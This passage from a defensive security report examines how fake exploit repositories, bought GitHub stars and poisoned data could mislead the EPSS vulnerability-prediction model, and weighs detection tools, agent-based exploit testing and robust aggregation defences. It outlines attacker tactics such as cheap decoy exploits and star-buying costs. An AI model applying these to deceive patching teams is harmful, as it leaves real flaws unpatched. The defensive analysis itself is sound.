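If working exploits made up a smaller share of repositories, a larger share of the classifier's positive results would be false, even though it would judge any single repository as well as before. The same happens with a medical test when a disease becomes rarer.

This calculation assumes that the new fakes are no more convincing than the old non-exploits, many of which were probably patches and scanners that weren't meant to deceive. An attacker who adapted to the classifier could make more convincing fakes. The owner of a repository controls its files, code and commits, so an attacker can influence this classifier far more than EPSS as a whole. Making a repository look like a typical exploit may also be easier than writing an exploit that works.

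### The WebRAT test

Empirical Security had a chance to test its classifier on fake exploits from a 2025 malware campaign. *From cheats to exploits*, a report on Kaspersky's Securelist site, describes how someone had used GitHub since at least September to spread WebRAT, malware that steals data from cryptocurrency wallets and online accounts and can spy on victims through their webcams. WebRAT had previously circulated as game cheats and pirated software.

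The repositories were advertised as containing exploits for recent, severe flaws. They had detailed descriptions with nearly identical advice on reducing the risk, which Kaspersky attributes to a language model. The supposed exploit was a password-protected archive containing the malware. Kaspersky thinks the bait was meant for students and inexperienced security professionals, because an experienced researcher would open such a file only on an isolated machine.

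Some of the named flaws already had a working exploit and others had none. For those with none, a tool that treats every mention of a CVE as an exploit would have recorded exploit code that did not exist. According to Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT*, security vendors commonly collect exploits from GitHub this way, sometimes with manual review afterwards.

The classifier in this test worked in two stages. Language models labelled the code, and a conventional classifier, trained on experts' judgements, turned those labels into a probability. None of the 15 WebRAT repositories scored above 64%. The company accepts a repository only at 87% or more, so it rejected all of them. (It refers to 15 CVEs, but Securelist lists 15 repositories that name ten different CVEs.)

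The high cut-off mattered because the company considers 64% "still pretty high". It can be strict because the classifier adds to a large collection of known exploits, and the company considers adding malware a worse mistake than missing one more PoC.

Fifteen rejections out of 15 are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. If such fakes had an 18% chance of passing, 15 rejections out of 15 would still happen about 5% of the time. The repositories also came from one campaign and resembled each other, so they are weaker evidence than 15 unrelated fakes would be. And whoever made them was trying to get people to open an archive, not to fool a classifier. A fake with plausible source code, like the Cisco one that h0wdy investigated, would be a harder test.

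### Looking for code that attacks its user

A different kind of tool looks for malware in exploit repositories. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) started with 92,602 repositories for CVEs from 2016 to 2024 and removed identical copies, which left 20,423. Removing identical copies would also save human reviewers work, although a copy with a single changed character counts as new.

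SecurePoC searches each repository for five kinds of clue:

- compiled programs
- web addresses
- public IP addresses
- text encoded in base64
- text encoded in hexadecimal

A fixed internet address is suspicious because someone writing a genuine exploit cannot know which system the user will test. The tool checks programs and addresses with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many malware scanners, and looks up IP addresses in a database of reported abuse. It processed 19,761 repositories in about six hours and found at least one clue in 5,874 of them.

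An experienced analyst then checked a random sample of 367 repositories with clues. VirusTotal marked programs or web addresses in 101 of them as malicious or suspicious, but the analyst confirmed only 33. The other 68 were probably false alarms. Exploits often contain hacking tools and behave like malware, so scanners also flag legitimate ones. If developers rejected repositories based on VirusTotal alone, about two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes.

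The analyst also checked 100 repositories in which SecurePoC had found nothing. Three contained encoded material that the tool had missed, but none was malicious. El Yadmani and colleagues estimate from the confirmed cases that about 2.5% of the repositories are malicious. They regard this as a lower bound, partly because it leaves out IP addresses and encoded text.

In a separate test, researchers at the security company Datadog ran SecurePoC on 49 malicious repositories from one group of attackers, who had hidden their commands in three ways. The tool produced a useful clue for each. The Datadog researchers had also noticed that the group's accounts starred each other's repositories, and El Yadmani and colleagues suggest adding such links between accounts to the tool.

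Like the team's earlier count of malicious repositories, SecurePoC misses fakes that harm nobody, such as Ikar's empty file. It could remove some false signals from a model's inputs, but not the simplest ones.

### Expert review

An expert can check whether the code makes sense for the flaw it is supposed to exploit, which is how Peterson recognised the fake libssh2 exploit. Peterson also looks for clues that are easier to check, such as a 200-word introduction that could have been 20 words. A careful forger can easily avoid a wordy introduction, but has to understand the flaw to write code that fits it.

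The React2Shell case shows how quickly exploits can be reviewed. This flaw, CVE-2025-55182, became public on 3 December 2025 and let outsiders run commands on servers that used React Server Components, a popular web technology. Baines (2025) reports in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that nearly all the first exploits were useless and AI-generated. A researcher called maple3142 published a working exploit on the afternoon of 4 December.

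Rapid7 had confirmed the working exploit by 4:30 p.m. US Eastern time that day, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). CISA added the flaw to its KEV list at 10 a.m. the next day, 17 and a half hours later. Expert review can therefore give an earlier warning than the KEV list, at least when the whole industry is watching. Someone choosing a decoy would more likely pick an obscure flaw, which experts would have less reason to review quickly.

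The number of exploits to review is a bigger problem. In the week to noon on 10 December, VulnCheck's reviewers approved 128 GitHub exploits for a single flaw, React2Shell, and blocked another 127. Across all flaws, they averaged nearly 80 reviews a day in the first seven and a half months of 2026. VulnCheck has not published an error rate for these reviews.

Reviewers can't save time by looking only at popular repositories. Of the 128 approved exploits, 72 had no stars and 21 had one, so requiring at least two stars would have excluded 93 of them (73%).

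Experts also have to decide what counts as an exploit. One React2Shell repository could test for the flaw by triggering it but could not run commands, so VulnCheck recorded it as an information leak. Another used the flaw to install a filter that blocked further attacks. Two competent teams could classify such cases differently, and a model trained on one team's decisions would learn that team's definition.

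### Running code against a vulnerable system

Running an exploit provides the most direct evidence that it works, and AI agents have made automated testing cheap. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, describes a system of five agents built at the software company Dynatrace:

1. The first agent collects information about the flaw.
2. The second builds a small web application around the vulnerable version of the real software package.
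3. The third plans an attack.
4. The fourth carries it out in an isolated environment.
5. The fifth writes detection rules based on what happened.

A separate language model judges each step of the attack from the application's responses, its source code and the state of the server. It does not use the attacking agent's claims of success. On the four-level scale, 0 means no evidence of exploitation, 1 means the attack triggered the flaw, 2 means it had a serious effect, such as exposing data, and 3 means it gained full control of the system.

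| Result | Number of CVEs | Share of the 603 tested |
|---|---|---|
| The agents could not build or start the application | 179 | 29.7% |
| Level 0 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Level 1 | 81 | 13.4% |
| Level 2 | 295 | 48.9% |
| Level 3 | 33 | 5.5% |

FORGE triggered 409 of the 603 flaws, or 67.8%, at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. At that price, testing every CVE in Epoch AI's count for 2026 would cost about $164,000. FORGE could not test them all, because it covers open-source web software and libraries and leaves out memory-corruption flaws in languages such as C. An audit of 91 of its verdicts found that 92.3% were fully supported. The attacking agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so current models would probably succeed more often.

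FORGE writes its own exploits and does not test published ones. A success shows that someone could exploit the flaw in a simplified application designed to be easy to attack, but not that a particular GitHub repository works. Testing that would require running the published code against the application, which Shaikh did not try.

### Successes that are not real

A supposed exploit can appear to succeed without exploiting anything. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to write exploits for 20 flaws in Java software. Each exploit had to run without crashing, check that the attack had worked, and only then print a success message. In some settings, it also had to reach a point in the software that an automatic analysis had linked to the flaw.

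Of 338 runs, 116 passed these checks. The researchers then traced which parts of the software each exploit had reached. Only 65 had reached the code known to be vulnerable, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. Nobody was trying to cheat in this experiment, but a forger could write a program that simply prints the success message.

According to the security company Miggo, many early React2Shell exploits ran only because they came with imitations of the server's internal components, and they did not work on real applications. A tester who ran such an exploit against the target supplied with it would have wrongly concluded that it was real.

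Testers can reduce this risk by controlling both the target and the evidence. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent copies the exploit into a fresh environment, runs it again and collects its own evidence. In the paper's example, the second agent tried several settings and could not find the expected error. Testers could also run the exploit on the patched version, where it should fail.

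*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) points out that many successful exploits cause no crash or obvious anomaly. The system it describes searches the output for signs of success and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. This leaves some uncertainty about whether an exploit worked, even after the code has been run.

### Why a failed run does not prove a fake

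A genuine exploit can fail because of the system it is tested on. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, had two groups of security researchers each try to reproduce the same 150 flaws from published proofs of concept and compare results.

| Outcome | Number of flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from the published information alone | 42 | 28.0% |
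| Worked after repairs | 76 | 50.7% |
| Never worked | 32 | 21.3% |

The PoCs for 108 flaws failed at first, and dismissing them all as fakes would have been wrong for at least 76 of those flaws. The testers repaired many of the failed PoCs by combining several reports on the same flaw or asking a language model to fill in missing details. Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux exploit, failed at first only because of an incompatible compiler version.

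The 32 lasting failures are not evidence of fakes either. In 22 cases, the testers could not set up the environment, for instance because the software was closed-source or the vulnerable version was no longer available. Another eight reports lacked necessary information, and two failures remained unexplained.

Published reports often leave out what a tester needs. Dang and colleagues found that only 58% of reports gave the steps to trigger the flaw, and only 0.8% described how to recognise success. Many security advisories provide no exploit to test. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of the advisories it sampled lacked a complete proof.

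FORGE's results also show that one system's failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw can't be exploited. An earlier system, CVE-GENIE, rebuilds the original software, whereas FORGE builds a small application. CVE-GENIE had reproduced 316 of the flaws in FORGE's test set. FORGE failed on 89 of those, mostly because it could not build the application, but it succeeded on 182 of the 287 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce.

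In the study by Dang and colleagues, repairing PoCs by hand took an average of three hours per flaw when the PoC was code and five and a half when it required manual steps, not counting the time to set up the environment. At three hours each, the 17,800 items that VulnCheck reviewed by mid-August would have taken 53,400 hours, or more than 40 people working full-time. A more realistic approach is to run only the exploits that could change a patching decision, such as the only known PoC for a flaw just below the cut-off.

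### Working code that nobody uses

Even a perfect test of whether an exploit works would leave the forecast uncertain, because attackers have no use for many of the flaws they could exploit. How easily a flaw can be exploited in a test application seems largely unrelated to its EPSS score. FORGE triggered 68.6% of the flaws with scores below 0.1% and 62.5% of those with scores of 10% or more. However, the second group contained only about 32 CVEs, and Shaikh compared the results with EPSS forecasts, not recorded attacks.

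This also lets an attacker get around every check on the code by publishing a real exploit for a flaw that no one wants to attack. At FORGE's average cost and success rate, 30 such exploits would cost about $66, although they might need changes to work outside the test applications. The classifier, the expert and the test system would all correctly accept them. These decoys would still signal some real risk, because a working exploit makes an attack easier and someone may eventually use it.

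Exploits that don't work can still help predict the EPSS label, because EPSS also counts failed attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that Amazon's cloud division saw many attackers trying public React2Shell exploits that do not work in practice. A filter that accepted only working code would therefore remove some signals that correctly predict the label. During the first day of React2Shell, the fakes on GitHub would have set a flag that wrongly indicated working exploit code, although the danger was real.

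The strictest filter may therefore not be the best one for a prediction model. Developers could test this by training the same model with different versions of the PoC input, such as any mention of a CVE, code that looks like an exploit, and code that works, then comparing the forecasts. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

Genuine interest in an exploit can be just as misleading as faked interest. Attackers may ignore a popular, working exploit because the software is rare or they have easier targets, and nothing in the repository shows whether its audience includes criminals.

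Later data does not always settle the matter. Empirical Security warns users of its Global Model that "no observed activity" does not mean no attack took place. If a flaw with a working exploit shows no activity for a year, the exploit may have been a decoy, an honest publication that attackers ignored, or a tool for attacks that no sensor detected.

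## Designs that limit the damage a false signal can do

Some false signals will pass any content check, so a prediction model also has to give reasonable scores when a few of its signals are false. Developers can limit the effect of each source, combine models that learn from separate data, and rely less on features that are easy to fake. These designs all weaken or delay some genuine warnings too. Patching teams can protect themselves further by basing decisions on more than one score.

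### Limits on a single source

Suciu and colleagues found that attacks usually fail more often when the attacker can change fewer features. The exception was StingRay's attack on an image classifier, which succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker could change the whole image and 78% when they could change only three-quarters of it. Smaller changes had fewer side effects on other predictions. Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, so losing access to some of them may not hinder an attacker much. Limiting which features an attacker can change probably helps most when the protected features carry different information from the rest, as with Metasploit and Twitter.

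A model that relies on sources outsiders cannot write to will often give later warnings, because exploit code usually reaches GitHub before anyone packages it for Metasploit, and CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it or tried to.

Developers can keep using a source that anyone can post to, such as GitHub, but cap its effect on the score. In the EPSS formula, a cap of 1.5 on what GitHub can add to the total would multiply a flaw's odds of exploitation by at most e^1.5, or about 4.5. A flaw at 1% could rise to at most 4.3%, and only flaws that already scored above 2.4% could cross a 10% threshold through GitHub alone. The cap also limits the effect of a genuine exploit, so an obscure flaw would stay below the threshold until there was confirmation from a second source. Ordinary boosted trees make the cap hard to impose because one path through a tree can test several sources,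 so developers would need a separate set of trees for each source.

Model designers could measure popularity by counting distinct, established accounts, whereas version 5 of EPSS adds up GitHub stars without removing repeat users. However, "established" is hard to define. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), an early version of the study by He and colleagues, found that the profiles of fake stargazers looked like those of average users, but many had highly abnormal activity. A rule based on months of varied activity should therefore work better than one based on a complete profile. It would ignore honest newcomers, so a new exploit would take longer to reach any given count. GitHub would also have to compute the count, since outsiders can no longer list who starred a repository.

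Another option is to damp sudden jumps. runZero's *Divining risk*, a 2025 report by a company that sells network-discovery tools, gives 30 days of EPSS scores for CVE-2023-40477, a flaw in the file archiver WinRAR. The score was usually 12.5%, jumped to 27% or 32% for a single day on four occasions, and reached 94% on the last day. Suppose EPSS had moved its published score only a quarter of the way towards each new result:

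new published score = old published score + 0.25 × (today's result − old published score)

A one-day jump to 27% would have raised the published score to just 16%. But a lasting rise to 94% would not have pushed the published score past 50% until the third day, and an attacker who kept up the fake signals for three days would have got the same result.

A longer delay would stop more campaigns, since most of the repositories that bought stars in the data from He and colleagues were active for less than ten days. But ten days is too long to wait for a warning about a flaw like React2Shell, which CISA listed as exploited two days after it became public. Developers could reduce this problem by letting reviewed evidence, such as a KEV listing or an exploit that experts have confirmed, take effect at once.

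### Why a median resists a minority of false sources

Suppose the developers train five models, each on a different source: exploit code, public attention, the CVE record, attack tools and past exploitation. They publish the median of the five scores. An attacker who controls two of the sources can make those two models give any score, but the median will still fall between the lowest and highest scores from the other three.

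If an attacker controls two of five models, the median score still lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. At least three of the five scores, counting the median itself, are as high as the median or higher. The attacker controls only two, so at least one of those three is honest, and the median cannot exceed it. At least three scores are also no higher than the median, so one of them must be honest too, and the median cannot fall below it. The same argument works for any number of models as long as the attacker controls fewer than half.

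In this invented example, the attacker wants to inflate a flaw that scores 4%.

| Situation | The five scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 9% | 4.8% | 4% |
| The attacker raises the two lowest to 99% | 4%, 6%, 9%, 99%, 99% | 43.4% | 9% |
| The attacker raises the three lowest to 99% | 6%, 9%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 62.4% | 99% |

With two false sources, the median changes far less than the mean but still more than doubles, so a team with a cut-off of 8% would patch this decoy. The median is guaranteed only to stay within the range of the honest scores, which is a weak guarantee when the honest models disagree widely.

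The median also fails to reflect a danger that appears in only one or two sources, as often happens on the first day of a new flaw. Developers could instead publish the second-highest score, so that high scores from two models would be enough to produce a high result. An attacker would then need two false sources to push the result above the honest range and four to push it below.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a general version of this design, which splits the features among several models and combines their predictions by vote. If an attacker fakes one feature in every training example and in the item under test, only one model uses that feature, so at most one vote changes. The method works with boosted trees. For numerical predictions it uses the median, following *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification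 for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022). With an odd number of models, the median is above a patching threshold exactly when most of the predictions are, so a guarantee about the votes also covers the patching decision.

The protection reduces accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on temperature forecasts with 128 features and house price predictions with 352. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature, and a price prediction as correct if it was within 15% of the true price.

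| Dataset | Features an attacker could fake without spoiling at least half of the predictions | Correct predictions without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 85.3% |
| Temperature | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 1 | 84.6% |
| House prices | 3 | 65.5% |

Part of the loss comes from separating features that are more informative together. For example, a model that uses only exploit code cannot give a PoC more weight when attackers can reach the flaw over the internet. The median of several separate forecasts also needs recalibrating before it can be used as a probability.

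Hammoudeh and Lowd divided these features at random, which would be a poor choice for EPSS. A random split could put version 3's three counts of Twitter posts into three different models, and one network of fake accounts would then control three votes. Developers should instead group features by who can write the data behind them.

### When several sources repeat one fake

Taking the median of five models' scores limits the damage only if the attacker controls fewer than three of the models, and one act can corrupt several. A fake GitHub repository that bots and websites publicise distorts the scores of both the exploit-code model and the attention model. If a CNA then adds the repository's link to the CVE record, the attacker controls a third model and can set the median.

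Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. If the five sources are independent, the chance of corrupting at least three is about 0.9%. If GitHub is one of the five and two of the others repeat its data, the chance rises to 10%, because corrupting GitHub corrupts all three.

Developers can correct for this by tracing each signal to its origin and giving everything that began on GitHub a single vote. That would leave three models in the example, and the median of three tolerates only one false source. Tracing also takes work, because a news story may not cite its source.

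All five models also share their labels, so they could all learn the same wrong rule from a false sighting of exploitation. The median would then offer no protection. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee therefore assumes correct labels.

### Splitting the training examples

A related defence splits the training data by example instead of by feature. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe how it works:

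1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, using nothing but the content of that example.
2. The developers train a separate model on each group.
3. All the models vote on each new item, and the most popular answer wins.

An attacker who inserts one bad example changes one group and so at most one vote. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is therefore

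tolerance = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 80 of 101 models vote "not exploited" and 21 vote "exploited", the result can withstand 29 changed votes, which is half the 59-vote margin, rounded down. Those changes would leave the vote at 51 to 50, and one more would reverse it. This guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poisoned examples, whereas defences such as RONI and Micromodels have to detect them.

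The guarantee is weaker on harder tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that are harder to classify.

One defence against an attacker who changes only labels divides the training examples into groups and trains a model for each. Every model sees all the examples but only its own group's labels, and the models vote on each prediction. At least half of the predictions withstood more than 600 false labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. This design would suit defending against false sightings of exploitation, because 30 falsely labelled decoys could change at most 30 votes, no matter how much fake traffic the attacker sent. However, it assumes that the features are trustworthy.

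The guarantee is weaker against the usual attack on exploit predictors, which changes the features of existing CVEs. Levine and Feizi count each change as two, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered example may move to a different group. In the example above, the tolerance would drop from 29 to 14. Developers could avoid the double count by assigning examples to groups by CVE number, which an outsider cannot change.

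A bigger problem is that an attacker can easily alter many CVEs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that majority-vote defences assume few poisoned examples relative to the size of the training set. Suciu's strongest attack altered 500 CVEs. If these were spread at random over 101 groups, about 100 groups would contain at least one. The guarantee would then no longer apply, although the attack might still fail because each model would be trained on only about five altered CVEs.

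This table compares the two ways of splitting the data, assuming 101 groups of CVEs in one case and a separate model for posts in the other.

| Attack | Votes it could change if each model gets some of the CVEs | Votes it could change if each model gets one source |
|---|---|---|
| A false exploitation label for one CVE | 1 | All |
| Fake posts about 500 CVEs in the training data | About 100 of 101 | 1 |
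| Fake posts about the CVE that the model is scoring | All | 1 |

Developers could split the data by both kind of evidence and CVE, but each model would then train on one kind of evidence and few exploited CVEs. Even with more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, 101 groups would get only about 180 each.

Splitting the training data among several models and having them vote may offer close to the best possible guarantee against poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that any defence can tolerate at most roughly N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learning method needs to predict correctly. If the conjecture holds, splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses such a method. Exploited flaws are rare and varied, so n is probably large and the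 limit low.

### Making fakes expensive

Voting schemes are built on the assumption that an attacker either controls a source or does not. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, instead deals with people who can change their features by spending effort or money. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a basic version in 2016, in which the developer first chooses a scoring rule. People who know the rule then change their features if the benefit outweighs the effort or money required, so the developer has to choose the rule with that response in mind.

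In a simple additive model, suppose a decoy's total is D points below the patching cut-off. One unit of feature i adds wᵢ points and costs cᵢ to fake. An attacker will use whichever feature is cheapest per point, so

cost of the decoy = D × the smallest value of cᵢ / wᵢ

Suppose each GitHub star adds 0.01 points and costs $0.12, while a Metasploit module adds 2 points and takes $4,000 of skilled work. An attacker who needs 2 points can buy 200 stars for $24 instead of writing a module. Giving the module more weight would not deter anyone from buying stars. If a successful decoy is worth $500 to the attacker, the developers have to cut the weight of a star below 0.00048 points, about a twentieth of its original value, to make the stars cost more than the decoy is worth.

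Defenders could also raise the cut-off. If crossing it is worth $60, an attacker can afford 500 stars. A rule that would normally flag a flaw at 12 stars would have to wait for more than 512 to be sure that an attacker had not bought all the stars above 12. Most exploits with only genuine stars would never reach that number. Under the theory, defenders should therefore give little weight to features that are cheap to fake, or set much higher cut-offs for them than they would need if everyone behaved honestly.

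This may be too cautious for exploit prediction. It assumes that everyone who would profit from faking a signal does so, but there is little evidence that anyone fakes signals to change a score. As long as fakes are rare, a signal that is easy to fake still carries information. Suciu and colleagues also object that such game-theoretic models assume perfect knowledge on both sides. The developers of EPSS do not know what a decoy is worth to an intruder, and prices change. FORGE's low costs suggest that even working exploit code is no longer reliably expensive.

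### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping features secret can make an attack harder without removing any of them from the model. In the Android malware test, this cut StingRay's success rate to 12% or less, and Suciu and colleagues consider it the most promising defence for that kind of linear model.

In the same experiments, secrecy sometimes gave little protection. Hiding 39% of an image from the attacker reduced StingRay's success against the image classifier only from 70% to 63%, and hiding 66% left it at 71%. In the Android test, hiding the learning method helped less than hiding features, and an attacker who practised on a different kind of linear model still succeeded 33% of the time. An attacker targeting EPSS can also learn from the published scores, which the simulated attackers could not do.

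Critics of EPSS argue that its secrecy prevents defenders from finding mistakes. In CERT/CC's 2022 critique, a member of the EPSS working group complained that only a handful of people had access to the code and data, and that the group had no formal oversight of the model. Mayuresh Dani of Qualys, quoted in an article by the security company ReversingLabs, objects that EPSS uses text from references "without actual verification". Outsiders cannot test that objection on the current model or check the model's labels.

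Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different information. The case for secrecy is stronger for sensor locations and individual detection rules than for test results. CERT/CC accepts that Fortinet and AlienVault should not reveal exactly where their sensors are. An attacker could use those locations directly, but would gain much less from a measured error rate for the exploit-code classifier.

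One compromise would be to give independent researchers audited access. They could sign a confidentiality agreement, add fake signals to a private copy of the model, and publish how far the scores moved. They could also check a sample of labels against the original traffic. After replacing a version of the model, the developers could release its code and non-commercial inputs, though an attacker would learn something about the new version from them.

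The developers could help patching teams by using SHAP values to explain individual scores. A team that saw that most of a rise came from GitHub popularity would know to check the repository before interrupting other work. An attacker who saw the same explanation would learn which fake signal had worked. Naming the source but not its exact contribution would reveal less to attackers. Delaying the explanation by a few days would also reveal less, but would make it useless for urgent decisions.

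### Alerts on unexplained changes

A patching team can look for suspicious scores without access to the model, but scores change too often for it to investigate every change. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* cites a 360-day study in which an average of 677 EPSS scores changed per day.

Large jumps are rarer, and runZero found only 73 CVEs whose scores rose by 50 percentage points or more in a day between 17 March and 15 April 2025, the first month of EPSS version 4. More than 300 scores dropped sharply in the same period. Of the 20 biggest risers, 18 were on neither CISA's nor VulnCheck's KEV list. runZero recommends using a list of the biggest risers as a starting point for finding new threats, but a successful campaign of fake signals could produce the same pattern.

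Twelve of the 20 rises happened on 15 April, all for flaws with CVE numbers from 2023. A change in the model or its data is a more likely cause than a dozen simultaneous attacks on flaws of the same age. A team should therefore check whether similar CVEs moved on the same day before it suspects manipulation.

A threshold of 50 points would also miss most useful decoys, whose scores may only need to rise from 9% to 11% to cross a team's cut-off. A better alert would flag CVEs that cross that cut-off without a matching event, such as a KEV listing, a reviewed exploit or a new version of the model. Whoever receives the alert should check the evidence rather than ignore the score, because an unexplained rise can also be the first sign of a real attack.

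### Decision trees and combined rules

SSVC, the decision tree that CISA uses, limits the effect of a false signal because its result depends on the answers to several separate questions. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* gives the possible answers on exploitation as "none", "public proof of concept" and "active". A fake exploit that deceived the analyst could change "none" to "public proof of concept". It could not change the answer on harm to the organisation's mission and to people's well-being, which the organisation determines itself, so a flaw in unimportant software would be a poor decoy.

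CERT/CC suggests using a high EPSS score to help answer the exploitation question in the SSVC decision tree, if an organisation's network resembles those that supply data to EPSS. This would let a spoofed score influence the decision. The team could limit the damage by letting a score raise the answer no higher than "public proof of concept" and requiring direct evidence for "active". The main drawback of SSVC is the work it requires. runZero argues that most teams do not know their own systems well enough to judge the effect of an attack.

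Simpler rules combine existing scores and lists. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) tested a rule that selects a CVE if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it either is on CISA's KEV list or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. The test used 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023, 90 of which security vendors had publicly reported as exploited. Some of the counts of selected CVEs are calculated from the published percentages.

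| Rule | CVEs selected | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or above | 16,182 | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| On CISA's KEV list | About 105 | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or above | About 900 | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| KEV or EPSS, and CVSS of 7 or above | About 850 | 9.1% | 85.6% |

The combined rule achieved nearly the same coverage as the CVSS rule with about a nineteenth of the effort. But the KEV list alone did better than the combined rule on both measures. The comparison favours the list, because Shimizu and Hashimoto used the list and the EPSS scores as they stood at the end of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. CISA may also have relied on some of the same vendor reports.

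KEV and EPSS together covered 85 of the 90 exploited flaws. KEV alone covered 41 of these, EPSS alone covered seven, and both covered 37. The severity filter then removed eight of the 85, and Shimizu and Hashimoto think two of those may have deserved priority.

This test involved no fake signals, and neither did the comparison in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* or Empirical Security's test of EPSS version 5. But the structure of the combined rule shows where an attacker could interfere. Because the rule accepts either KEV or EPSS as evidence, a spoofed EPSS score can add a decoy that isn't on the KEV list. The rule also requires a CVSS score of 7 or above, so a CNA that underrates its own flaw can keep it off the urgent list even when CISA has confirmed attacks. A safer rule would exempt KEV entries from the severity filter and schedule them to be patched first, so that decoys could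 not use up the time set aside for them.

### Low scores

An attacker who hides a flaw behind decoys or poisoned data succeeds only if the team treats a low score as a reason to wait. Low scores are weak evidence of safety even when nobody interferes. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* covers 600 Microsoft flaws and reports that fewer than 20% of those CISA listed as exploited had scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* reports that more than 22% had no EPSS score before exploitation.

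Some kinds of flaw score low for reasons unrelated to their danger. CERT/CC found that EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to known exploited flaws in internet-connected devices, and advised against using EPSS to protect industrial and medical networks. Sensors on ordinary office networks are unlikely to record attacks on such equipment.

Even an accurate low score covers only 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* extends it to a year by assuming that the monthly probability stays the same:

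one-year probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

A flaw at 1% would then have about an 11.5% chance of exploitation activity within a year. A team can allow for this by setting a patching deadline for every flaw on an important system, whatever its score. The deadline adds work but limits how long a false low score or decoys can keep a dangerous flaw unpatched.
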